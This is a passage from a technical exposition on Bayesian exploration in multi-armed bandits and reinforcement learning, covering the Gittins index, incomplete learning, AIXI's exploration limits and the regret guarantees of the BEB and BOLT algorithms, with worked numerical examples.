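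Under discounting there is no last round, and the same comparison uses discounted sums. Never trying the action is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Trying it is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ if it is good, and $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ if it is bad, since the agent then earns nothing in the first round and 0.5 from the next round on. Weighting these by $p$ and $1-p$ shows that a trial pays if

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

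The threshold is about 0.091 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.0099 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An optimistic agent has no such threshold. The two rules therefore disagree less when the agent gives future rewards more weight, because a patient Bayesian rejects only actions that are very unlikely to be good.

### Planning over beliefs

This calculation was easy because a single trial settled the question. When rewards are noisy, the agent has to consider what it would do after each possible result, including whether to try again, and what it would do after that. The standard method is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow. The agent's belief has to be part of the situation. For an MDP with known rewards and unknown transition probabilities, the equation is

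$$V(s,b) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', b') \right\}.$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current posterior, $P_b$ is the transition probability averaged over that posterior, and $b'$ is the posterior after the agent sees the move from $s$ to $s'$. A policy that takes a maximizing action in every pair $(s,b)$ is Bayes-optimal.

Nothing in the equation explicitly rewards exploration, but it implies an exploration bonus, which is easiest to see in a bandit, where there is only one state. If $\hat\mu_i$ is the posterior mean reward of arm $i$ and $b_i'$ is the belief after playing it, the agent chooses the arm with the highest value of

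$$\hat\mu_i + \gamma\left( \mathbb{E}[V(b_i')] - V(b) \right).$$

The bracketed term is the value of the information from one play of arm $i$, assuming that the agent plans optimally afterwards. It can't be negative, because the agent could ignore the result and keep its existing plan. So the Bayesian, like UCB1, adds a bonus to its estimate of an uncertain arm. In *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022) call this bonus a learning premium and derive an approximation to it for agents whose remaining uncertainty is small.

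With $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $V(b) = 5$ if the agent never tries the untested action. After a trial, the expected value of $V$ is $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 5 = 5.25$, so the bonus is $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$. The untested action scores $0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275$, less than the known action's 0.5, so the agent doesn't try it. The two scores are equal at the threshold, $p \approx 0.091$.

Calculating the bonus this way requires $V$, which can rarely be computed. For coins with uniform priors, a belief consists of the counts of heads and tails for each coin. Two coins have about 42 billion possible sets of counts for up to 1,000 tosses in total, which a computer can handle, but ten coins have about $5 \times 10^{41}$. In an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, each step can go 40 ways, so looking ten steps ahead involves about $10^{16}$ paths. Dimitrakakis (2011) notes in *Robust Bayesian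 reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that finding an optimal policy remains intractable even when the agent has narrowed the possibilities to a finite set of MDPs.

Dimitrakakis's own approximation is limited to policies that choose actions from the current state, ignoring anything the agent has learned since it made the plan. The agent recomputes the policy as its belief changes. The calculation is manageable because the work grows only linearly with the number of MDPs considered, but it leaves out the benefit of reacting to new evidence. In the running example, an agent that solved this restricted problem exactly would never try the untested action when $p$ is below 0.5, because the trial's result couldn't change the plan. The algorithm uses a sample of MDPs from the posterior, so with a small sample it explores partly by chance.

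### The Gittins index

For one important class of problems, Gittins found an exact solution that avoids the combined state space. Imagine that the agent has to pay a fixed price for every round in which it plays an arm, and may stop whenever it likes. The *Gittins index* is the highest price at which playing the arm is still just worthwhile. As Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the index of arm $i$ is

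$$G_i = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t R_i(t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

where $R_i(t)$ is the arm's expected reward under the agent's belief after $t$ plays, and $\tau$ is the round in which the agent stops. The stopping rule may depend on the results so far. The fraction is the discounted reward per discounted round of play, and the agent looks for the stopping rule that makes it as large as possible.

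For the untested action, the best rule is to play once, stop if the reward is 0, and otherwise continue for ever. The expected discounted reward is $p/(1-\gamma)$, and the expected discounted number of rounds is $p/(1-\gamma) + (1-p)$. The index is therefore

$$G = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.53. The agent would give up a certain reward of up to 0.53 per round to try an action whose expected reward is only 0.1, because it gives up that reward for many rounds only if the action turns out to be good. The known action yields 0.5 per round, so the agent tries the untested one. Setting $G = 0.5$ gives the threshold $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ again.

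Gittins proved that always playing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. The agent can compute each arm's index without considering the other arms, so the computation grows linearly with the number of arms, while the number of combined beliefs grows exponentially. This is surprising because the bonus from the Bellman equation depends on every arm through $V$. In the example, information about the untested action would be worth less if the known action gave 0.9.

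The theorem requires that playing one arm gives no information about another, that an arm doesn't change while the agent plays others, and that the horizon is infinite with a constant discount factor $\gamma$. Under such discounting, an arm's index stays the same while the agent plays other arms. With a fixed number of rounds, the index falls during that time because fewer rounds remain to use a discovery. Ranking arms by their current indices can then lead to the wrong choice.

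The index strategy is not always optimal for finite horizons. Lattimore gives counterexamples with Gaussian rewards, correcting an earlier claim that it was. It is optimal when there are only two arms and one is known, the case Bradt and colleagues solved. With two unknown arms, Lattimore found that it approximates the Bayes-optimal policy well, and its regret is of the same logarithmic order as UCB's.

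### How the Bayesian bonus differs from UCB's

The finite-horizon index is defined the same way, but without discounting. In the running example, an agent with $n$ rounds left would give up a sure reward of up to $pn/(pn + 1 - p)$ per round to use the untested action. With $p = 0.01$, that is 0.91 when 1,000 rounds remain, 0.50 when 100 remain, 0.09 when 10 remain, and 0.01 in the last round. The index falls because the agent has fewer rounds left in which to use a good result, even though its opinion of the action hasn't changed.

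The same happens with noisy rewards. Lattimore studied arms whose rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1, under a Gaussian prior. For an arm with posterior mean $\nu$ and posterior variance $\sigma^2$, and with $m$ rounds left including the current one, the index is

$$\nu + \sqrt{2\sigma^2 \log B}, \qquad \text{where} \quad 1 \le B \le \frac{m}{(\log m)^{3/2}}.$$

When $\log m$ is below 1, the bound uses 1 in its place. Lattimore also proved a lower bound on $B$ that has the same form, up to a constant factor, when $m$ is large, so the formula describes the index closely in long runs.

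This looks very much like UCB. With a flat prior, an arm the agent has tried $s$ times has posterior variance $1/s$, so the Bayesian bonus is $\sqrt{2 \log B / s}$. The UCB bonus, with the constant 2, is $\sqrt{2 \log t / s}$. The formulas differ only inside the logarithm, where $B$ depends on the number of rounds still to come and $t$ is the number already played.

The table compares the two bonuses for an arm that the agent has tried 4 times, in a run of 1,000 rounds. The Bayesian column uses the largest possible $B$.

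| Round | Bayesian bonus, at most | UCB bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| 500 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| 990 | 0.74 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.86 |

The actual Bayesian bonus is somewhat smaller. Lattimore found that setting the constant in the lower limit to 1/4 gives an excellent approximation, which puts the bonus at about 1.13 in round 100. Early in the run, the two agents would often make the same choice. Near the end, the UCB agent still adds almost two standard deviations of the noise to the arm's average, while the Bayesian's bonus shrinks to zero, so in the last round the Bayesian plays the arm with the highest posterior mean.

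The formula also shows how unlikely a possibility must be for a Bayesian to ignore it. Under the posterior, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its index is at most $1/B$. As $m$ grows, that chance shrinks roughly as $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The threshold in the running example shrinks similarly, since $n > (1-p)/p$ is equivalent to $p > 1/(n+1)$. With a thousand rounds left, a Bayesian takes seriously about a one-in-a-thousand chance that an action is much better, but not a one-in-a-million chance.

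### Looking one observation ahead

The Gittins index doesn't apply to most MDPs, where actions affect what the agent can do next. A common shortcut is to value a trial as if the agent would learn nothing more afterwards. Dearden, Friedman and Russell used it in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's Q-value, which is the total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally from then on. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the method as an alternative to solving the belief-state problem by dynamic programming.

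The agent asks what it would gain by learning the exact Q-value of an action. There are two ways in which the knowledge could help:

- the action that looks best turns out to be worse than the runner-up's expected value, and the agent switches to the runner-up;
- another action turns out to be better than the expected value of the current favourite, and the agent switches to that action.

In each case the gain is the difference between the two values, and otherwise it is zero. The average gain over the agent's distribution for the Q-value is the action's *value of perfect information*, or VPI. The expected loss from trying the action is the favourite's expected Q-value minus the action's own. The agent chooses the action with the highest VPI minus expected loss, which is the same as adding VPI to each expected Q-value as a bonus and picking the highest total. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*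 (2013) uses the same rule for an agent that learns an explicit model of the environment.

A single trial rarely reveals an arm's exact value, so VPI is only an upper bound on the value of one observation. The *knowledge gradient* instead values the observation a trial would actually give. For each arm, the agent calculates how much it expects the highest posterior mean to rise after one more result from that arm. It multiplies this by the number of rounds that would remain and adds the product to the arm's posterior mean. This is the correct value of a trial if the agent has to stop learning right after it.

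That assumption can make a useful trial look worthless. Suppose a known coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a new coin has a uniform prior. The new coin's posterior mean is 1/2, and one head would raise it to only 2/3. The agent would still prefer the known coin whatever the first toss shows, so the knowledge gradient for the new coin is zero. The agent believes there is a 30% chance that the new coin is better, but under this rule it never tosses that coin, even with a million rounds left.

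Two tosses could change the agent's choice, because two heads in a row, which have probability 1/3, would raise the posterior mean to 3/4. One plan is to toss the new coin, give up on it at the first tail, and keep it for good after two heads. The trial tosses lose about 0.22 heads on average, since the agent makes the second only after a head. With 1,000 rounds, the plan has a net gain of about 16 heads, and it comes out ahead whenever more than 15 rounds remain. VPI has the opposite fault here and overvalues the first toss. Knowing the new coin's exact bias would add 0.045 heads per round, or about 45 over the whole run, but the first toss alone can't produce any of that gain.

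In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (2010), Frazier and Powell studied this effect in problems where an agent has a fixed budget of measurements before picking the best option. The marginal value of information is not concave, so a later measurement can be worth more than an earlier one. They found that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly.

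Suppose the agent has four new coins and four tosses, and must then choose between the new coins and the known one. Tossing each new coin once is worth nothing, because even a success raises a coin's estimated success rate only to 2/3, which is below the known coin's rate. Putting all four tosses on one coin raises the expected success rate of the final choice by about 0.027. Tossing two coins twice each and leaving the other two untossed raises it by about 0.028, the most that any fixed allocation achieves.

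This difficulty comes from the kind of observation available to the agent. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024), the value of information is concave when the decision-maker gets the most useful signal possible for each amount of information. A small amount of information could then be a small chance of learning the truth outright, which is worth something because the truth might change the decision. An agent with a coin can't choose its signal, since one toss always provides the same weak evidence.

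The Gittins index avoids the mistake because its definition covers every stopping rule, including those that need several good results before the agent commits. For the new coin with 1,000 rounds left, the plan above earns about 0.749 heads per round of play. The finite-horizon index is therefore at least 0.749. This is higher than the known coin's 0.7, so the agent tosses the new coin even though the first result can't change which coin it prefers.

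## When does a Bayes-optimal agent never find the best action?

A Bayes-optimal agent tosses the new coin in the last example because it looks more than one result ahead. But it still permanently declines some trials, and sometimes the action it declines is the best one available.

### The running example with one chance in twenty

When the discount factor is 0.9, $p = 0.05$ is below the Bayesian agent's threshold, so the agent takes the known action in every round. The optimist tries the untested action once and then keeps whichever action is better. The table gives their discounted rewards.

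| | Untested action is good (5%) | Untested action is bad (95%) | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Optimist | 10 | 4.5 | 4.775 |
| Agent told the truth in advance | 10 | 5 | 5.25 |

In one environment in twenty, the Bayesian agent never discovers the better action and earns 5 units less than it could have, half of the available reward. This is its regret in that one environment. Averaged over the prior, the optimist earns 0.225 less than the Bayesian agent. The optimist never loses more than 0.5, but it loses that much in 19 environments out of 20.

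Suppose 100 Bayesians and 100 optimists each have an untested action, and 5 of every 100 such actions are good. The Bayesians lose 5 units in each of the 5 cases where the action is good, for a total of 25. The optimists lose 0.5 units in each of the other 95 cases, for a total of 47.5. The Bayesians' advantage depends on the prior being about right. If 10 of the 100 actions were good and the Bayesians still believed that 5% were, the Bayesians would lose 50 units and the optimists 45.

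### How bad luck becomes permanent

This Bayesian never collects data on the untested action. An agent that does experiment can also end up with the wrong action. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows this for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller chooses between two prices for each customer and sees only whether that customer buys, so the problem is a two-armed bandit with yes-or-no results. A seller who maximises expected discounted profit has a positive probability of settling on the less profitable price for ever. Two sellers who face the same demand can therefore end up charging different prices because their early customers behaved differently.

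We can calculate how often this happens in an example with two coins. The known coin lands heads half the time. The new coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds that the new coin is the 70% one by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of tails minus the number of heads. The optimal policy is to toss the new coin until tails lead by some number $b$, then use the known coin forever.

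Until the agent gives up, a good coin earns 0.2 heads per round more than the known coin, and a bad coin earns 0.2 less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain over always using the known coin works out as

$$0.805^b - 0.345^b.$$

The two numbers are the averages of $0.9^T$, where $T$ is the number of tosses until tails first lead by one. The average is 0.805 for the bad coin, where tails usually take the lead soon, and 0.345 for the good coin, where tails may never lead. The gain is 0.46 for $b=1$, 0.53 for $b=2$ and 0.48 for $b=3$. It is largest at $b=2$, so the agent gives up when tails lead by two.

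A coin that lands heads 70% of the time still has tails leading by $b$ at some point with probability $(3/7)^b$. For $b = 2$ that is about 18%. Nearly one good coin in five gets abandoned by an agent that makes no mistake in its calculations. More patient agents wait longer before giving up:

| Discount factor | Lead of tails at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good coin |
|---|---|---|
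| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.27% |

Once the agent stops playing the new coin, it never plays it again, because the coin's Gittins index is below 0.5 and, unlike a UCB1 index, doesn't rise while the coin goes unplayed.

If the rival arm is also unknown, an agent that abandoned the better arm after a bad run can still return to it. This happens if the rival's index falls below the level at which the better arm's index stopped changing. But suppose the rival's true mean is above that level. As results accumulate, the rival's index settles near its true mean, and there is a positive probability that it never falls below that level on the way. In that case, the agent never returns to the better arm.

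In *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) proved a more general theorem for finitely or countably many independent arms, with a constant discount factor and an infinite horizon. Each arm has a finite number of possible types, each with its own reward distribution. Whenever an optimal strategy selects an arm, there is a positive probability, under at least one of that arm's types, that it will remain an optimal choice for ever.

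If the arm that survives forever is the best one, the agent has not failed. But the arms are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the others from the surviving arm's type. Learning is incomplete whenever another arm still has some probability of being better than that type.

Banks and Sundaram show that better types survive more often if the reward distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a higher reward is always stronger evidence for a better type. Coins have this property. Without it, a type with a lower average reward can be more likely to survive. Banks and Sundaram apply their results to job search, where the arms are jobs and a worker may stay permanently in one that is not the best match.

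Brezzi and Lai (2000), as quoted by Jacko, give a simple proof in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* that optimal learning is incomplete in the discounted multi-armed bandit. "Endogenous data" are data that the agent's own choices generate. The proof extends Rothschild's result beyond two arms with yes-or-no rewards, and Banks and Sundaram's beyond priors with finitely many types.

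A different policy could avoid this problem and be just as good on average only where two arms have tied indices. According to the optimality theorem in *The Gittins Index* (2025), when an agent advances one of several independent Markov chains at a time, a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects a chain with the highest index. In a discounted bandit, the agent's belief about each arm is such a chain, so an agent that returns to an arm with a lower index to recheck it gives up some expected reward.

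### What changes without discounting

All of these theorems assume discounting, and the table of coins suggests why that matters. As the discount factor approaches 1, the chance of abandoning a good coin shrinks towards zero. Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, studied this limit for arms with yes-or-no rewards whose success rates are independent draws from a common prior. Under a mild condition on that prior, the optimal policy tends to the rule of least failures, which plays the arm that has failed least often and breaks ties by choosing one with the most successes.

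This rule leads to complete learning. Any arm with a success rate below 1 keeps failing, and once it has failed more times than the others, the agent switches to another. The failure counts therefore rise together, and the agent tries every arm infinitely often. Jacko therefore lists the claim that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning among the myths about bandits. The claim is true with discounting but not in Kelly's limit.

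Complete learning doesn't guarantee good results, though. If two coins land heads 30% and 50% of the time, getting equal numbers of tails from them requires tossing them in proportion to 1/0.7 and 1/0.5, so the worse coin gets about 42% of all tosses forever. Robbins's rule of staying after a head and switching after a tail gives it the same share. An agent that followed the limiting rule literally would know which coin was better, but would still get about 83 fewer heads per 1,000 tosses than if it always tossed that coin.

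No agent with a discount factor below 1 behaves like that indefinitely. According to Kelly, as reported by Jacko, the discounted optimal policy has three stages. It first follows the rule of least failures, which Kelly calls information gathering, then departs from it more and more, and finally always plays the same arm. A higher discount factor makes the gathering stage longer and the final choice more reliable, but the agent always settles on one arm eventually, with some chance that it is the wrong one.

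### Environments that can change

What an agent learns about a bandit arm stays true, but in a more general environment a worthless action can later become valuable, so settling permanently on one action is riskier. The standard model of a Bayesian agent in this setting is AIXI, an idealisation that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer can run. AIXI assigns positive prior probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under that prior.

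Even a prior this broad doesn't guarantee that AIXI finds the best action. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns *on-policy*, meaning that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of those it doesn't take. They credit Laurent Orseau with proving that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In some, its value does not converge to the best value achievable from its current situation.

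A small example shows how this can happen. Action A gives 0.5 in every round. Action B gives 0 for ever with probability 1/2. Otherwise it gives 0 at first and 1 from some round $k$ onwards, where each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ has probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. If the agent tries B in round $L$ and gets 0, it can exclude every $k$ up to $L$. The probability that B will ever pay is then

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + 2^L},$$

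which is 1/3 after a failure in round 1, 1/9 after one in round 3 and 1/17 after one in round 4.

With a discount factor of 0.9, discovering B gains at most 5, and a trial loses 0.5 if B never pays. Once $q$ falls below 1/11, no plan that includes another trial is worthwhile. The agent therefore makes at most four trials if B never pays. Let $N$ be the round of the last one. If B instead starts to pay in round $N+1$, the agent sees the same results, so it makes the same choices and takes 0.5 forever, although B now pays 1.

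The agent in this example has a reasonable prior that includes the true environment, and it updates correctly. But its belief about B stops changing, because $q$ stays the same for as long as the agent takes A. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI likewise explores too little and keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. They mention optimism and an added exploration component as remedies.

The Bayes-optimal agent stops trying B because it maximises expected discounted reward, not because of its posterior. Thompson sampling uses the same posterior, and Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that it is asymptotically optimal for countable classes of stochastic environments. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and draws again. In the example, each draw has a probability $q$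 of being an environment in which B eventually pays. This probability doesn't fall while the agent leaves B alone, so sooner or later the agent draws an environment in which B already pays, and tries B again.

### Error or fair price?

A Bayes-optimal agent that settles on an inferior action has not made a mistake by its own standard, because no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior and discount factor. The agent knew from the start that it might abandon the better action. The agent with two coins could cut its chance of abandoning a good coin from 18% to 0.27% by continuing to toss it until tails lead by seven. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would reduce its expected gain from 0.53 heads to 0.22, because it would lose more by tossing bad coins for longer than it would gain by abandoning fewer good ones.

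The case for settling is stronger when there are many actions. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider $K$ arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. There is no noise, so one trial reveals an arm's reward. After $t$ rounds, no algorithm has more than a $t/K$ chance of having tried the best arm. But an agent that tries the arms in order can expect to find one within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum after about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, however many arms there are.

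With an unlimited supply of arms, an optimistic agent never stops searching, because the next arm might always be better than the best so far. Thompson sampling doesn't stop either. Russo and Van Roy calculate its discounted regret as $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, against at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ for an agent that settles for the first good-enough arm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these are 50 and at most 10.

The smaller figure is easy to reconstruct. The search takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds at an average regret of 1/2 each. The arm that ends it then falls short by $\varepsilon/2$ on average, in rounds whose discounted weights add up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total is roughly

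$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

which is smallest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or 0.1 here. A Bayes-optimal agent does almost the same without any instruction to settle. The Gittins index of an untried arm is $(1-\sqrt{1-\gamma})/\gamma$, about 0.909, so the agent keeps the first arm that pays at least that much. It has no chance of finding the best arm, and an agent that insisted on finding it would do far worse.

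This argument doesn't carry over completely to Rothschild's seller. Russo and Van Roy's agent knows the exact reward of the arm it keeps and that no other arm can beat it by much, but the seller doesn't know how much the other price would bring in. In the running example, the Bayesian agent accepts a 5% chance of receiving half of what it could have forever. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the prior and the discount factor, and an error in either can make accepting it a mistake.

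Discount factors are particularly suspect. A shop with 100 customers a day and an interest rate of 5% a year has a discount factor per customer of about 0.9999987, which lowers the threshold in the running example to roughly one chance in 750,000. A shop that discounts at this rate would test almost anything that could be better. If a programmer sets the discount factor in the shop's pricing software to 0.9 to make the calculation easier, the software will give up on good prices for no economic reason.

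An agent that discounts future rewards can also learn completely with little loss of expected reward if it can postpone the learning. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) studied a Bayesian who trades current reward against information. They showed that policies that learn every parameter the data could identify can come arbitrarily close to the optimal expected reward. Other policies equally close to the optimum behave very differently in the long run.

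In the running example, an agent could take the known action for 50 rounds and then try the untested one. Discounted to the first round, the expected loss from the trial is $0.225 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.001, which is too small to be the only objection to complete learning. But after the fiftieth round, the expected loss from a trial is 0.225 again, so an agent that recalculates will put the trial off once more. To learn, it would have to stick to a plan that it no longer considers best.

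The defence of settling also assumes that whoever runs a trial gets the benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, examine what happens when this assumption fails. Agents arrive one after another, like customers who share their reviews on a platform. Each agent controls a fixed number of rounds, sees the full history and follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its own rounds. There are two arms with unknown success rates, each trial has a small cost, and an agent may skip a round.

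Each agent has some reason to explore for its own sake, but Banihashem and colleagues prove that these small amounts of exploration don't add up to enough. For any fixed number of rounds per agent, there is a positive probability that the agents abandon the better arm after a limited number of trials, so Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. The result holds whether an agent cares about the sum, the maximum or the minimum of its rewards.

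The Bayesian in the running example lives for ever, discounts its rewards and has one known arm, yet it never learns which arm is best. Banihashem and colleagues' remark that such failures cannot happen in earlier models of agents that live for ever and discount rewards is therefore too strong. Their reason is that each agent in those models could eventually learn the best arm alone.

Their theorem shows a failure that no single agent's preferences can justify. For example, with the known coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the new coin with a uniform prior, an agent with only five rounds gets fewer heads on average if it tosses the new coin, so 200 such agents in succession would never toss it. A single agent with the same 1,000 rounds would. Even tossing the new coin 20 times and then keeping whichever coin looks better yields about 35 more heads on average than always tossing the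 known coin.

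## What does each rule guarantee, and against which standard?

A Bayes-optimal agent that settles on the worse of two coins has done as well as possible on average, but badly in the environment it is actually in. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard. A policy is good by the *Bayesian* standard if it has low regret on average under a known prior, and good by the *frequentist* standard if it has low regret in every environment, including the one where it does worst. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines both standards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that only the Bayesian approach needs a prior, and that agents built for the frequentist standard often explore by optimism or at random.

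### Every environment or the average

A frequentist guarantee implies a Bayesian one. If an agent's regret is at most 100 in every environment, its average regret is at most 100 under any prior, because an average can't exceed the largest value. UCB1's worst-case bound therefore also limits its Bayesian regret, even though UCB1 doesn't use a prior. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a stricter measure, the average regret over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. An optimistic algorithm without a prior has such a guarantee under every prior, because its original bound holds in every MDP.

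A bound on average regret does not guarantee the same bound in every environment. For example, regret averages 5 across 100 equally likely environments if it is 500 in one and zero in the other 99.

The two standards meet under the hardest possible prior. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) includes a theorem that the Bayesian regret under the worst prior equals the *minimax regret*, which is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The running example shows why. Suppose $n$ rounds remain, and the agent tries the untested action in the first round with probability $q$ and otherwise never. Its expected regret is $0.5n(1-q)$ if the action is good and $0.5q$ if it is bad. The two are equal at $q = n/(n+1)$, where both are

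$$\frac{0.5\,n}{n+1}.$$

A Bayesian agent with $p = 1/(n+1)$ is exactly at the threshold for a trial. Its average regret is also $0.5n/(n+1)$, whether or not it tries the action, and no policy has a lower average under that prior. A policy's worst-case regret is at least its average, so no policy has a worst case below $0.5n/(n+1)$.

With 1,000 rounds left, the minimax agent tries the action with probability 1,000/1,001, so it behaves almost exactly like an optimistic agent. A Bayesian agent declines to try the action only if it assigns a prior probability below 1/1,001 to the action being better.

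### Optimism with the Bayes-optimal policy as its target

Optimism can also be used to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, which is usually impossible to compute. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) gave, to their knowledge, the first guarantee of this kind. Their agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities. At every step, it plans for the rewards of the next $H$ steps.

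The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. The agent estimates the probability of moving to a state by that state's share of all observations, real and imaginary. If $n$ is the total for a state-action pair, the agent adds a bonus of

$$\frac{2H^2}{1+n}$$

to the pair's reward and computes the best $H$-step plan, treating its current estimates as fixed. Kolter and Ng call the algorithm BEB, for "Bayesian Exploration Bonus".

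The size of the bonus reflects how much the agent could still learn. One more observation of a pair changes its estimated probabilities by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total. Within its window of $H$ steps, the agent makes at most $H$ observations, which shift the estimates by at most about $2H/(1+n)$. The rewards in the window add up to at most $H$, so this shift changes their expected total by at most $2H^2/(1+n)$. The bonus is therefore at least as large as anything a Bayes-optimal agent could gain from learning about the pair within the window. BEB always overestimates the Bayes-optimal value, but the overestimate shrinks as observations accumulate.

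The rest of the proof follows the one for R-max, with the Bayes-optimal policy as the benchmark. With probability at least $1-\delta$, BEB's expected reward over the next $H$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy's on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{SAH^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. In this version the agent stops updating its estimates for a pair once $n$ exceeds $4H^3/\varepsilon$.

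With 10 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4 billion steps before constants and the logarithm. The usual PAC-MDP bounds at the time were of order $S^2AH^6/\varepsilon^3$, or 400 billion steps. BEB needs fewer because it only has to gather enough data that further learning would hardly change the reward it expects, not enough to learn the true transition probabilities.

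Kolter and Ng point out that the two bounds use different benchmarks. Theirs, which is easier to meet, is the Bayes-optimal policy starting from the agent's current belief. If bad luck has given the agent a false belief about some action, the benchmark policy starts from the same false belief. An agent can therefore stay close to this benchmark at every step and still never find the best action.

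Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, report errors in Kolter and Ng's proof. They discussed the errors with Kolter and Ng and consider them fixable. They also derive a bound for BEB under discounting, of order $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound for their own algorithm, BOLT, has $H^2$ in place of $H^4$. $H$ is the number of steps the agent must plan ahead to approximate the infinite discounted sum, about 150 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

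BOLT puts the optimism into the transition probabilities, which are the unknown part of the problem. For each action, the agent picks the next state it would like to reach and plans as if it had seen that transition $\eta$ extra times. If 2 of 8 observations led to the desired state, setting $\eta = 10$ raises the estimated probability of reaching it from 2/8 to 12/18. Setting $\eta = H$ guarantees optimism, because $H$ real observations couldn't be more favourable than $H$ imaginary ones. The raised probabilities never exceed 1, whereas BEB's bonus can be far larger than any real reward.

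This difference matters when the agent uses large parameters. Araya-López and colleagues ran both algorithms on a five-state chain with small rewards at one end and large ones at the other. With independent priors for all transitions, an agent with no bonus collected an average total reward of 230 over 1,000 steps. BEB collected 343 with a bonus parameter of 1 in place of $2H^2$, but only 165 with a parameter of 150. BOLT fell only from 290 to 279 when $\eta$ rose from 7 to 150, the value its theorem requires. BEB's theorem would require a parameter of 45,000, so its guarantee covers an impractical version of the algorithm.

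### Bonuses that shrink too fast

BEB's bonus falls in proportion to $1/n$, while UCB1's falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring the logarithm. Kolter and Ng's second theorem shows that for any agent whose exploration bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$, with $\beta$ constant and $p > 1/2$, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimal policy by more than a fixed amount on an unbounded number of steps. No such agent, including BEB, is PAC-MDP, because the user can't bring its failure probability below 0.15.

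The proof uses a bandit with two actions. The uncertain action gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while the known action always gives slightly less than 3/4. After $n$ trials of the uncertain action, its average reward typically differs from 3/4 by about $0.43/\sqrt{n}$. A bonus that shrinks faster than this eventually becomes too small to offset a typical underestimate.

Suppose the bonus is $1/n$ after $n$ trials, a known action yields 0.703, and an uncertain action succeeds with probability 0.75. After 22 trials of the uncertain action, its bonus is 0.045. With probability about 16%, 14 or fewer of those trials succeed, so its average plus bonus is at most 0.682 and the agent switches to the known action. The agent may also have switched earlier. Once it switches, the uncertain action's average and bonus stop changing, so the agent never switches back, and it loses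 an average of 0.047 per round from then on.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem's bandit is chosen after $\beta$ is fixed. For BEB with $H = 10$, $\beta$ is 200, and the construction needs about 850,000 trials and a known action whose reward is only 0.0002 lower than the uncertain one's. Kolter and Ng therefore remark that the theorem implies little loss even in the worst case. With a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, however, a larger $\beta$ makes failure rarer, because the bonus and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

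### Does the exact Bayesian policy fail too?

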